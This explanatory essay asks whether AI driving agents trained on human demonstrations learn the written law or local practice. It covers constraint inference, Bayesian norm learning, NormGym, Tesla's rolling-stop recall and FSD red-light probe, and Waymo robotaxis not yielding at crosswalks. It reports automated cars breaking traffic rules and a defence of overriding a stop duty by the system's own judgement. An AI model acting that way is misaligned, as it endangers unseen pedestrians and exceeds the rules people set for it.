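# When local law and local practice disagree about what an AI agent should learn

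## The law, what people do, and what an agent learns from watching

Many AI agents learn how to behave from records of what people do. A driving system may learn from hours of human driving, and an office assistant from logs of office work. People break written rules every day, often with no consequence, so these records include violations as well as skill. When law and practice disagree, whoever builds the agent has to decide whether it should follow the law as written, what most people in the place do, or some standard that stays the same everywhere. Much of the evidence comes from traffic, because speed limits are numerical and roadside counters can measure how many drivers obey them. The same problem arises wherever officials overlook violations or take bribes to allow them.

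Some 20 mph roads in English towns are through roads with light traffic and no camera, bend or junction to slow drivers down. According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025), 76% of cars at sites like these exceeded the limit in 2024, and 10% exceeded it by more than 10 mph. The department warns that its few 20 mph sites are untypical, since most 20 mph roads are quieter residential streets. On 30 mph roads, where its data are sounder, 43% of cars exceeded the limit. The compliance rate, meaning the share of people who obey a rule when it applies to them, was therefore 24% at the 20 mph sites and 57% at the 30 mph sites. If a self-driving car is trained on the drivers who use one of these 20 mph roads, how fast should it go there?

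### How an agent learns from watching

Imitation learning trains an agent to reproduce the behaviour in demonstrations, which are records of what people did in particular situations. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) calls it the standard approach for "end-to-end" driving, in which one model turns sensor data into a planned path. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the agent to output the action the person took in a given situation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that behaviour cloning is fragile, because one small error can carry the agent off the demonstrated path and lead to further errors.

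A weakness that matters more for a question about law is that nothing in the training marks an action as lawful or unlawful. If the driver did 27 mph, the agent scores full marks for 27 mph. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) says that the training objective of learned driving planners in general does not explicitly encode traffic regulations, so developers must either hope that compliance comes with the data or filter out unlawful paths afterwards.

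*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a model trained on expert demonstrations. The model kept to a safe-speed rule 100% of the time in clear weather, on wet roads and on bends, but only 43.6% of the time on icy roads, because the experts it learned from did not always comply. Further training guided by the written rules raised that figure to 100%. This is a good result, but it depended on the researchers' earlier decision that the rule was right and the experts were wrong.

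In reward inference, the agent infers the goals behind a demonstrator's behaviour (a short journey, a smooth ride, some distance from the lorry ahead) and then pursues the same goals. In constraint inference, the agent works out from demonstrations which actions the rules forbid, usually from what people avoid.

Liu and colleagues illustrate constraint inference with a grid. An agent wants the shortest path from start to goal and at first plans a straight line. The expert in the demonstration took a detour. The agent infers that the squares on its own line which the expert never visited must be off limits, marks them, and plans again. If the new path still differs from the expert's, it marks more squares, and so on until the two paths agree. Leaving out a term that keeps the behaviour varied, the problem the agent solves in each round is:

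maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

Here s is the situation and a the action at each time t. The reward r measures what the agent gains, the cost c measures how far an action breaks a constraint, and γ gives later moments less weight. E is the average over possible outcomes, and ε is the amount of breach allowed. The constraint is hard when ε is zero, while a larger ε allows some breaches as long as the average stays within ε. Reward inference estimates r, while constraint inference estimates c, usually with r supplied by the designer.

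The designer supplies r because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same conduct. A driver who drives at 28 mph on the English road may want to go no faster, or may want to do 40 but treat 30 as the real limit, and the log would be the same in both cases. The method also assumes that the demonstrators obey the constraints it is meant to infer, but three in four drivers on that road do not.

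Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) tried to drop that assumption in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*. Their agent works out what goal each person was pursuing and generates other plans that would have reached it. Anything in those plans that people did not do becomes a candidate prohibition. In the basic version, a single observed breach permanently removes a prohibition, so one car at 21 mph would erase the 20 mph limit. Their extension keeps a prohibition if the ratio of times people avoided the act to times they did it passes a threshold. On the English road that ratio is 24 to 76, so the limit survives only if the designer sets the threshold below about 0.3, and the designer has no basis in the data for choosing a value that low.

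Other methods rely on observing sanctions, the penalties or open disapproval that follow a breach. Oren and Meneguzzi note that these methods work where people break norms regularly and others visibly punish them. Drivers speed regularly, and police in England and Wales issued 2.52 million fixed penalty notices for it in 2022, according to the Department for Transport. But a notice that arrives days later does not appear in a log of what happened on the road.

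People do better, partly because they start with beliefs about which norms exist. In the experiment behind *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), many participants were certain that a norm existed before they had seen anyone act, so watching someone break it lowered their belief from a high starting point. An agent trained on logs alone has no such prior belief. Even an agent built to learn norms can make mistakes. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a learning agent placed among three experienced ones often concluded that a norm did not exist when it was merely hard to satisfy.

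### What people do and what they approve of

Social scientists separate the descriptive norm, what people commonly do, from the injunctive norm, what people think one ought to do. In *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, Zhang and Steinbach (2026) reported survey answers from about 2,700 licensed US drivers. While 48% said they had driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway at least once in the previous 30 days, 83% believed that people important to them would disapprove of it. The second figure measures the injunctive norm only indirectly, because it reports drivers' beliefs about other people's opinions. A driving log records the speed but not a passenger's disapproval or the driver's own view that he should have left earlier instead of speeding.

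The injunctive norm, meaning what people approve of, does not always support the written rule. For *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 58 US drivers and surveyed more than 16,000. Many focus-group participants considered about 10 mph over the limit acceptable. In the survey, 49% agreed that driving with the flow of traffic was safer for them than obeying the limit, and AAA (2026) reported from the same research that three in ten agreed that "No one actually drives the speed limit." The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but Americans seem to accept driving 10 mph over the limit and disapprove of 15. Even if an agent could learn what people approve of, it would still not have learned the law.

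### Law in books and law in action

Roscoe Pound, an American legal scholar, raised an older form of the question in his 1910 article "Law in Books and Law in Action". Decoux translated it into French, with a commentary, in *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique* (2016). Pound began with Tom Sawyer and Huck Finn, who want to free Jim by digging under the cabin where he is held. Huck suggests using some old pickaxes, but Tom insists on knives because prisoners in books always dig with them. They dig until about midnight and get blisters. Tom then throws down his knife and asks Huck for another. Huck offers his own, but Tom throws that away too and asks again. Huck finally understands and hands him a pickaxe, and Tom goes back to work without comment.

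Pound thought that the law has always required one thing while courts and officials quietly did another. He distinguished the rules that are supposed to govern dealings between people from the rules that actually do. An agent trained on records of what people do would learn the rules they follow in practice, while one trained on legal texts would learn the official rules.

Pound was concerned mainly with the practice of the courts, as Decoux notes, whereas a driving agent watches ordinary motorists. Pound also wrote for lawyers, who could narrow the gap between law and practice by modernising the law and giving judges room to fit it to the case. The designer of an agent has to choose what it should learn while law and practice still disagree.

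### Four gaps that look the same in a log

A record of people departing from the text of a rule can come from at least four different situations, and an agent should learn something different from each.

Driving slightly over the speed limit is usually a tolerated violation, meaning that officials know it is common and usually leave it unpunished. The American drivers whom Steinbach and colleagues studied typically expected enforcement to begin 10 to 12 mph over the limit. Philip Brown reports in *My Car Broke the Law* (2018), a post for the Michigan Technology Law Review, that police tolerance in Britain generally fits a formula of 10% plus 2 mph, which comes to 35 mph on a 30 mph road. The limit still matters because drivers and police both count upwards from it.

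People don't judge conduct against a dormant law. Pound mentions statutes that punished giving a cigarette to an adult more severely than blackmail, and others that legislators passed to please voters and never meant anyone to enforce. An agent that learned to share cigarettes by watching people ignore such a statute would hardly have learned a vice. Some lawyers would go further and invoke desuetude, the doctrine that a law can lose its force through long disuse.

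Sometimes an apparent breach is a lawful exception that the observer cannot see. On British single carriageways under the national limit, cars may do 60 mph and vans 50, but a van built on a car's body counts as a car in the Department for Transport's figures. The limit for a given van depends on its laden weight and construction. Roadside counters cannot detect either, so the department publishes no compliance figures for vans on these roads. If an agent follows two white vans at 57 mph, only one of them may be speeding. An agent that concludes from both that drivers often ignore the van limit would be wrongly counting the lawful driver as evidence.

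The worst case is a practice that benefits the officials who should prevent it. Pound's example is the "third degree", the bullying interrogation of suspects, which he described as an everyday part of criminal investigation although the law in the textbooks protected prisoners from it. It saved officials work, because extracting a confession is easier than going out to look for evidence. Rich suspects with lawyers got the protection the law promised, while poor ones were starved or beaten until they confessed. In a log this would look much like the speeding tolerance, since it was common, regular and unpunished. But we can't tell from the lack of punishment whether anyone approved, because the people who should have punished the practice were the ones engaged in it.

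An agent needs information from outside the log to tell these cases apart, because counting breaches and sanctions won't do it. It needs to know the weight of the van, the history of the statute, and whom the practice benefits and harms.

### Three candidate answers

One answer is that the agent should follow the written rule, as stated in a statute, regulation or official sign, whether or not anyone enforces it. On the English road, the car does 20. The rule is public and set in advance, and the agent need not guess at anybody's motives. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to prefer this approach, since Brown expects that US courts would likely find a manufacturer negligent if its car broke a traffic law, even by 1 mph. But he objects that strict obedience to a safety rule could make driving less safe. In his hypothetical example, a car is merging onto a crowded highway and can reach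 the only safe gap by going 1 mph over the limit. A car that can never exceed the limit may have to brake hard instead, which the drivers behind it do not expect.

If surprise is the danger, the agent could follow prevailing practice, what most people in a place do in a given situation, and drive at the speed of the cars around it. Other road users would then find it easier to predict. Brown leans somewhat this way, favouring a permitted margin that matches police tolerance. But "do what most people here do" also endorses the third degree in a police station where most officers use it. Copying may also make a practice more common. Zhang and Steinbach found that drivers who saw risky driving as common in their neighbourhood were more likely to report doing it themselves. The causation could run either way, but if drivers do copy the traffic around them, they would also copy a large fleet of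 imitating cars.

The remaining candidate is a fixed standard that the agent applies everywhere, regardless of local law or practice. For example, a car might keep at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead in every country. Britain's Highway Code recommends this gap on faster roads, but a quarter of cars in the left lane of motorways in England and Wales leave less. Lax policing and corrupt officials cannot weaken or replace such a standard. But a single number doesn't suit all conditions. Liu and colleagues point out that cars merging on a motorway can safely sit closer together in slow, dense traffic and good weather, and need more room in fast traffic and bad weather. A designer can add conditions to the standard, but each one makes it more like a traffic code that a company has written for places whose voters never chose it.

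## Stop signs: what a system learns when most drivers roll through

In October 2020 Tesla sent a small group of customers a software update with a feature called "rolling stop", which let their cars roll through some stop signs. The cars ran a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. The feature worked at all-way stops, junctions where every approach has a stop sign and drivers must halt before taking turns. When nobody is coming, many American drivers only slow to a crawl, and Tesla had programmed its cars to do the same.

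*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to NHTSA, lists seven conditions for rolling through a stop sign. The owner had to have switched the feature on in the settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph, visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition wasn't met, the car came to a complete stop.

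The feature had been on the road for about 15 months when Tesla met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars, a step its filing describes as voluntary. Tesla switched the feature off in a software update, so no owner had to visit a garage.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter that "there were no safety issues". According to Insurance Journal (2022), he wrote that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians. Tesla's filing gives a maximum of 5.6 mph, though 2 mph may have been typical. Tesla also told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the feature. This is some evidence that the feature was safe, but the filing omits how many owners had switched it on and how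 many junctions their cars rolled through, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it.

Musk defended the rolling stop by pointing to its results, and a human driver who crawls through an empty junction would probably do the same. But Tesla's conditions for rolling through depended on what the software detected, and it may not detect everyone who is there. A full stop gives the car, or the person supervising it, another second or two to notice a cyclist that the cameras missed on the approach. The filing describes the defect as something that may increase the risk of collision, and it doesn't mention traffic law.

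### From a programmed rule to trained behaviour

Because Tesla's engineers wrote the rolling stop as an explicit rule, NHTSA could read its conditions and Tesla could switch it off. Tesla has since replaced much of its hand-written driving code with neural networks trained on recordings of human driving. If such a network has learned to roll through stop signs, that behavior depends on the same millions of numbers that make the car brake smoothly and keep to its lane, so an engineer cannot remove it by deleting a line of code.

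A developer who wants full stops can change the demonstrations, penalise the network during training for crossing the line without stopping, or add a separate check that overrides the network's plan. Changing the demonstrations is hard. If 20 drivers in 100 stop fully, each clip of a full stop would have to count 76 times as much as a rolling clip for full stops to carry 95% of the weight in training. People who stop fully also often have a reason to, such as a car already waiting or a child near the kerb. A network trained on more of those clips might learn to stop when somebody is there and still roll when the junction is empty, which is roughly the behaviour that led to Tesla's recall.

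NHTSA has since opened a much wider inquiry into FSD and traffic law. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), dated 7 October 2025, covers about 2.88 million cars and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most of the reports concern cars that ran red lights or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic. By 3 December, when the agency sent Tesla its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it had 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 mandatory crash reports and 4 media reports. The request also covers Tesla's "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control" feature, but its list of alleged violations does not single out stop signs.

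The cars probably did not learn these violations from people. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and at least some cars entered on red after coming to a complete stop. A cluster like that looks more like a system misreading the signals at one place than one copying human drivers, though NHTSA had not established a cause when it opened the inquiry. The agency understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem at that junction.

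One of NHTSA's questions could distinguish between the two explanations. For each incident with an alleged crash, the agency asked for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and records which signals and signs the system perceived, whether it perceived them correctly, and what it planned to do. If a car recognised a sign and planned to drive on anyway, poor perception can't explain the violation, and the car's training becomes the most likely explanation.

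Tesla has repeatedly asked for more time. Carrier Management (2026) reported that on 12 January 2026 Tesla told NHTSA it had 8,313 records left to review and could process about 300 a day. According to Electrek (2026), NHTSA first extended its 19 January deadline by five weeks, then moved the deadline for crash data, including video, to 9 March. In a memo of 20 March, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 17 April to answer the question about crash timelines.

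*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, on 6 July 2025. A Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a sign and hit a Honda that was turning left, killing the Honda's 82-year-old driver, Stephen Field. Local reports treated the crash as ordinary human error, but Lambert found that Tesla had told NHTSA its driver assistance was engaged. The system may have been FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance. "Failed to stop" could mean that the car rolled through slowly, as most drivers do, or that it never slowed down.

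### What 100 drivers can tell a learner

Imagine an agent that knows nothing of American law and watches 100 drivers reach an all-way stop. Twenty stop fully and 80 roll. Perhaps there is a duty to stop and 20% of drivers obey it. Or perhaps there is no duty, and 20% of drivers stop because they are cautious. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the evidence:

odds of a duty afterwards = odds before × P(20 stop, 80 roll | duty) ÷ P(20 stop, 80 roll | no duty)

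Under either explanation each driver stops with probability 0.2, so the probability of seeing 20 drivers stop and 80 roll through is proportional to 0.2²⁰ × 0.8⁸⁰ in both cases, and the ratio is exactly 1. The observations therefore don't change how sure an agent is of the duty, whether it began at 99% or 1%. Watching a million drivers would not help if the proportion stayed the same, so the agent can only separate the explanations using what it knew beforehand.

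Many learners assume some rate at which people obey rules. Suppose a learner assumes that 90% of drivers stop fully when they have a duty to, and that 20% would stop without one. Each full stop then multiplies the odds of a duty by 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, and each roll divides them by 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8. After 20 stops and 80 rolls, the odds have fallen by a factor of about 10⁵⁹, enough to outweigh any reasonable starting belief. The learner rejects a real law because it overestimated how often drivers obey. If it starts from even odds, it accepts the duty when 59 of the 100 drivers stop and rejects it when 58 do.

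The agent could infer a duty to stop if it had also watched similar junctions without signs, where only 5% of drivers stop. "No duty" would then predict about 5 full stops instead of 20. If the agent allows that a real duty might have a compliance rate of only 20%, the likelihood ratio becomes (0.2 ÷ 0.05)²⁰ × (0.8 ÷ 0.95)⁸⁰, or about 1.2 million to 1 in favour of a duty. But this comparison establishes only that the sign changes what some drivers do. A give-way sign could have the same effect, so the agent still would not know that the law requires a full stop.

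### What a ticket adds

Sanctions can break the tie. Say that a roll draws a ticket 1% of the time if there is a duty and 0.01% of the time if there is none, perhaps because an officer occasionally pulls over a roller for a broken light and the agent misunderstands. The chance of seeing at least one ticket among the 80 rollers is then:

with a duty: 1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.552

without a duty: 1 − 0.9999⁸⁰ ≈ 0.0080

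Seeing at least one ticket therefore favours the duty by about 69 to 1. An agent that starts at even odds becomes almost 99% sure of the duty, and one that starts at 1% moves to about 41%.

If none of the 80 gets a ticket, the odds of a duty to stop fall by a factor of only 2.2, so an agent that started at even odds would still put the chance of that duty at 31%. When enforcement is rare, a ticket is strong evidence of a duty but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it, so an agent would soon go wrong if it treated every unpunished roll as proof that rolling is allowed.

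The figure of 69 depends heavily on how rarely drivers who roll through get tickets for something else. If the ticket rate where there is no duty to stop is 0.5% instead of 0.01%, the ratio falls to about 1.7 and a ticket is very weak evidence. So the agent needs to know what the ticket was for. Police may also ignore slow rolls and ticket only drivers who cross at 15 mph. An agent that learned from those tickets would learn the speed at which officers start writing tickets, and could easily mistake it for the law.

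### How different learners treat the rollers

Imitation learning copies what drivers do without determining whether they have a duty to stop. If 80 of 100 drivers roll through a stop sign and 20 stop, a network that samples from their behavior will roll 80% of the time, and one that always picks the most common action will always roll. If the drivers who stop are at 0 mph at the line and the others are at 5 mph, a network trained to predict the average speed will cross at 4 mph, which no driver did. Training only on the 20 drivers who stopped produces a car that stops, but only because the developer chose the written rule when selecting the data.

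Constraint inference does address the question, but its early versions did little to accommodate drivers who break the law. Scobee and Sastry's 2020 method, for example, treats constraints as hard, so a path that breaks a constraint has zero probability if that constraint exists. The probability of all 100 demonstrations is the product of their individual probabilities, so one zero makes the whole product zero. As in the basic version of Oren and Meneguzzi's method, a single driver who rolls through therefore prevents the method from inferring a duty to stop, even if the other 99 stop perfectly. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this line of work as learning from "constraint-abiding experts".

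The designer can soften the constraint by allowing some average amount of breach, the ε in the earlier formula. If each roll counts as a breach of 1 and each full stop as 0, the 100 drivers average 0.8, so the constraint fits them only if ε is at least 0.8. An agent that learns this constraint can then roll through four of every five stop signs without violating it.

Bayesian rule learning treats a breach as unlikely rather than impossible. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, each agent starts with a probability for every candidate rule and assumes that everyone shares the same rules and mostly follows them. When an agent sees an action, it calculates how likely someone pursuing ordinary goals would be to take it under a given rule. The probability of action a in situation s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the action's long-run value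 minus the penalty for breaking the rule. Rolling through a stop sign has a lower Q if there is a duty to stop, which makes it less probable, but its probability never reaches zero.

This lets the system still infer a rule after seeing one driver break it. Under the 90% assumption above, the one driver who rolls through divides the odds that drivers have a duty to stop by 8, while each of the 99 who stop multiplies them by 4.5. But if 80 drivers rolled through, the system would still reject the rule, because counting each breach less heavily doesn't correct a wrong belief about how common breaches are.

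### Learning rules in an orchard

The test of the Bayesian method used a simulated world of apple trees beside a river, where three experienced agents followed five rules. Some were prohibitions, such as a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory, and others were obligations, such as the cleaner's duty to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watched the agents for 300 steps and had to pick out the rules from 68 candidates. It learned most of the five, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions of steps.

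The newcomer often missed the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples because the duty was hard to fulfill. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average confidence in this duty was only 0.4. A driver who rolls through a stop sign is usually unwilling to stop rather than unable, but an observer who counts only successes and failures will miss the rule in both cases.

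The newcomer also believed in rules that did not exist. With all five rules in force, it had accepted 83% of the real ones by the end, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. Some of its errors came from coincidences in the environment. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so nobody moved while the river was more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer sometimes concluded that moving then was forbidden. Similarly, an agent at a quiet junction might decide that left turns are illegal because it sees nobody make them, when the actual reason is that the road on the left only leads to a farm.

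In another experiment, agents died and were replaced by newcomers who knew none of the rules. A prohibition on taking too many apples passed down the generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations faded even when they lived for 600. Agents had fewer chances to see obligations carried out, since each applied to a single role, and agents unsure of a rule often abandoned a duty halfway through. A full stop is also an obligation, so if cars that sometimes roll through supply the training data for the next cars, full stops could become rarer with each generation. Six agents in an orchard are weak evidence about traffic, but the mechanism would be the same.

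None of these experiments included sanctions. The paper points out that sanctions are both evidence that a rule exists and a motive to comply with it.

### When every breach draws a penalty

NormGym includes sanctions. Li and colleagues placed language models in simulated cafés, shops and post offices with 6 to 10 agents in each. Each place had a hidden rule, such as a required exit door or a zigzag queue. The 50 rules were deliberately arbitrary, so that a model could not rely on customs it already knew. For 200 steps the model did its own errands and watched the others, at least one of whom broke the rule. Anyone who broke it immediately got a red X that everyone could see. The researchers then froze the model's stated belief about the rule and gave it new errands. A trial counted as a success only if the model finished them without breaking the rule.

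Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 55.3% of trials on a familiar layout, compared with 44.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a random half of the rules, the best human results for each rule averaged 88.0%. The errands themselves were easy, since Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals if violations are ignored. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so most of its difficulty was in finding out the rule.

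The models' beliefs improved most after their own penalties, less after they saw other agents penalised, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. It watched other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but revised this belief only after it received a penalty itself. Fine-tuning a small model for this kind of task raised its success rate from zero to 13.7% at best, but the model still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

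On a real road, though, GPT-5.6 Sol's persistence would have been easier to justify. NormGym penalizes every breach, so a single unpunished move shows that the move is allowed. If rolling through a stop sign draws a ticket only 1% of the time, a driver still has an 18% chance of rolling through 173 in a row without getting one. Learning from one's own penalties would also be slow and dangerous, since a car would roll through a hundred stop signs, on average, for each ticket it received. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is noisier than theirs and that rules in real communities can change.

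### Giving the agent the rule in writing

An agent with access to the traffic code need not guess from tickets. Sulc (2026), in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, combined demonstrations with one written rule at a simulated pedestrian crossing. The method uses modal logic, which deals with what must and what may happen. For each move a car could make, the model learns how far the move is permitted, on a scale from 0 to 1. The degree to which a rule φ holds in a situation w is approximately:

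□φ(w) = min over w′ of min(1, 1 − A(w, w′) + φ(w′))

Here w′ is a situation the car could be in next, and A(w, w′) is the degree to which the model permits that move. The term φ(w′) is 1 if the new situation obeys the rule and 0 if it breaks it. In Sulc's example, a car is at a red light. Before training, its model assigns 1.0 to waiting, 0.9 to driving off after the light turns green, and 0.6 to driving through on red. The rule that cars do not move on red therefore holds only to degree 0.4. Training treats the missing 0.6 as an error and lowers the value for driving through on red to about 0.03, while the value for driving off on green stays at 0.9.

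For the main traffic study, Sulc simulated 300 drivers in each run, all of whom obeyed a hidden norm: they entered the crosswalk only when the light was green, no emergency vehicle was present, and no pedestrian was closer than 3 metres. Pedestrians in the training data crossed only when cars had a red light, so the data contained no examples of a pedestrian near the crosswalk while cars had a green light. The written rule covered part of that gap by forbidding cars from being on the crosswalk at the same time as a pedestrian. Sulc also required the model to permit at least one move in every situation. He then tested the models on 2,000 new drivers, half of whom broke the norm.

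| Model | Violations flagged, pedestrian on crosswalk | Violations flagged, pedestrian 1–2 m away | Lawful waits wrongly flagged | Lawful drivers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of observed moves | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Demonstrations only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Demonstrations, with the rule as a later filter | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Demonstrations, the rule, and at least one permitted move | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

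The model trained only on demonstrations never flagged a car driving at a pedestrian on a green light. It had learned that green means go, and no demonstration contradicted that. Adding the rule as a filter afterwards caught these cases but left the car with no permitted move, because no driver had demonstrated waiting at a green light. Only the full model inferred that the car may wait there. It also treated pedestrians 1 or 2 metres from the crosswalk more cautiously, although that result varied a lot between runs. Sulc describes these studies as illustrations rather than benchmarks. In situations close to the demonstrated ones, the simple list did as well as any model.

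Sulc's drivers all complied, so the written rule filled a gap in the demonstrations, whereas at the stop sign it contradicts them. Sulc's model counts demonstrated moves as permitted, which would include all 80 rolls, but the full model also sets the permission to zero for any move the written rule forbids. A written rule requiring a full stop would therefore override the rolls, however many there were, before any training begins. It would also override a police officer waving cars through the junction, unless somebody had written that exception down.

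### Knowing about a duty and following it

Even an agent that is certain of the duty has to decide whether to stop. The formula in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* keeps the two matters apart. For a single rule it comes down to:

value of rolling = g − p × C

Here g is what the agent gains by saving a few seconds, p is its probability that the duty exists, and C is the penalty it assigns to breaking a rule. In this example, a full stop is worth 0 and g is 1. An agent that has seen a ticket may have p at 0.99. If C is 0.5, it rolls through even though it is almost certain that doing so breaks the law. If C is 2, it stops. An agent that started from even odds and saw no ticket has p at 0.31 and would stop only if C were above about 3.2. The designer has to choose C, because watching drivers can teach the agent only p.

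In the orchard experiments, the researchers set C high enough for agents to follow the rules they had learned. They argue that motivation is less of a problem for machines than for people, because designers can often build in the motivation to comply. GPT-5.6 Sol's result in NormGym partly supports this, since the model mostly followed the rule once it had learned it. But the model was also penalized for every breach, whereas a driving agent that rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction saves time and will almost never get a ticket.

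A very high C is not obviously right either. The same researchers observe that people decide when to follow a norm partly by thinking about what it is for. They suggest that agents should follow learned rules by default in familiar situations and adjust them in new ones. Musk defended the rolling stop with this kind of reasoning, on the view that a stop sign exists to prevent collisions and nobody was there to hit. But an all-way stop in a quiet suburb is a familiar situation, and one purpose of a full stop is to protect people the driver has not seen.

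Tesla knew about the duty to stop but decided that its cars could roll through an all-way stop when the junction seemed empty. The software had to identify the all-way stop first, and it made a full stop if any condition for rolling through wasn't met. Owners could use a setting to choose whether to allow rolling stops, until the recall removed that choice.

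## Crosswalks: Waymo's robotaxis and the duty to yield

Rolling through a stop sign at an empty junction harms nobody, but a car that doesn't yield at a crosswalk makes a waiting pedestrian give way. In late 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist for The Washington Post, tested how often Waymo's robotaxis would yield to him on his San Francisco street. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

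### Fowler's test

*Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) dates Fowler's Post article to 30 December 2024. Fowler uses the crosswalk to get to work and to take his children to the park. *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* describes a road with a 35 mph limit and a small median halfway across. Fowler would take one step onto the white stripes, stop, and watch the approaching Waymo. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, he did this more than 20 times, and the car stopped about three times in ten. In one week he recorded more than a dozen Waymos that didn't stop.

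He couldn't work out what made the difference. The cars stopped only some of the time, whether traffic was heavy or light, and even when he crossed with a second person. Darting into the street did make them stop, but he wasn't willing to cross that way.

Twenty trials give only a rough figure. If 6 cars in 20 stop, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, though even 52% would be poor compliance with a legal duty. One crossing also doesn't represent a whole city. Some of Fowler's friends found the cars too careful on quiet streets, while others found them too aggressive around schools.

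### What California law requires

Section 21950 of the California Vehicle Code requires a driver to yield the right of way to a pedestrian "crossing the roadway" in a marked crosswalk. According to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), the section also bars pedestrians from suddenly leaving the kerb and walking into the path of a car so close that it is an immediate hazard, and from unnecessarily delaying traffic while in the crosswalk. Another subsection, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21950*, requires drivers to use due care even when a pedestrian is careless.

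Fowler slightly overstated the law when he said that cars must always stop. It requires drivers to yield to someone who is crossing. A lawyer for Waymo might argue that a man who takes one step and then stands still isn't crossing. That argument seems weak, because he stood still only to see whether the car would stop, and a driver can hardly gain the right of way by making a pedestrian hesitate. A better defence is that some cars may have been too close to stop. At 35 mph, hard braking takes roughly 18 metres, so a car 10 metres away when Fowler stepped out could not have stopped for him. His count doesn't include distances, so some of the cars that passed him may have done so lawfully.

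Waymo did not admit to breaking any law, though it conceded that its cars could deal with pedestrians better.

### How often people stop

Fowler acknowledged that many human drivers don't stop either, but he didn't count them, as traffic engineers have. For *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Unsignalized Crossings* (2006), Fitzpatrick, Turner, Brewer and colleagues sent staged pedestrians to crossings around the United States and recorded how many drivers yielded. At six crossings with a median island, the average was 34%, but individual sites ranged from 7% to 75%. Where a crossing had only conspicuous signs and markings, 17% of drivers yielded on 35 mph roads and 61% on a 25 mph road. Where pedestrians could activate a red signal, more than 90% of drivers yielded.

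These figures are old and come from a few sites, but they suggest that a Waymo stopping for three pedestrians in ten was behaving much like an ordinary American driver on that kind of road. The compliance rate is also a poor guide to the law. The duty to yield doesn't weaken as the speed limit rises, yet drivers obey it least on fast roads, where a collision is most likely to kill. An agent that learned to yield by copying these drivers would yield least often where pedestrians are in the most danger.

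### What Waymo has said about its system, and what others have guessed

Waymo told Fowler that its cars look for signals that a pedestrian intends to cross, including forward motion, and account for the speed and proximity of other vehicles. It added that a Waymo might not stop if the cars beside it don't yield.

jmason.ie's *Waymos don't stop for pedestrians* (2025) repeats a much stronger claim, that Waymo "admits that it trains its robotaxis to break the law" and that Google executives ordered this to compete with Uber. Waymo's account, as reported by Slashdot, contains no such admission. In it, Waymo lists what the car considers but doesn't say whether engineers programmed those considerations or a network learned them from recordings of human drivers.

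The system could also have acquired the habit without copying any driver. Suppose a network learns from recordings of pedestrians to predict whether a person at the kerb will walk. On a fast road, most people wait because they have learned that few drivers yield. An accurate network will therefore predict that this person will wait too, and the car will carry on.

The trouble lies in which question the prediction answers. Two probabilities matter:

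P(pedestrian crosses | car keeps going)

P(pedestrian crosses | car slows down)

For a careful pedestrian like Fowler, the first probability is close to 0 and the second is close to 1. A system that acts on the first will drive past nearly every careful pedestrian and stop mainly for reckless ones, which fits Fowler's discovery that darting out worked. A duty to yield makes sense only if drivers act on the second, since the duty is meant to let people cross without risking that the car won't stop. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether the software estimates either probability, or which one.

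### Stopping alone on a wide road

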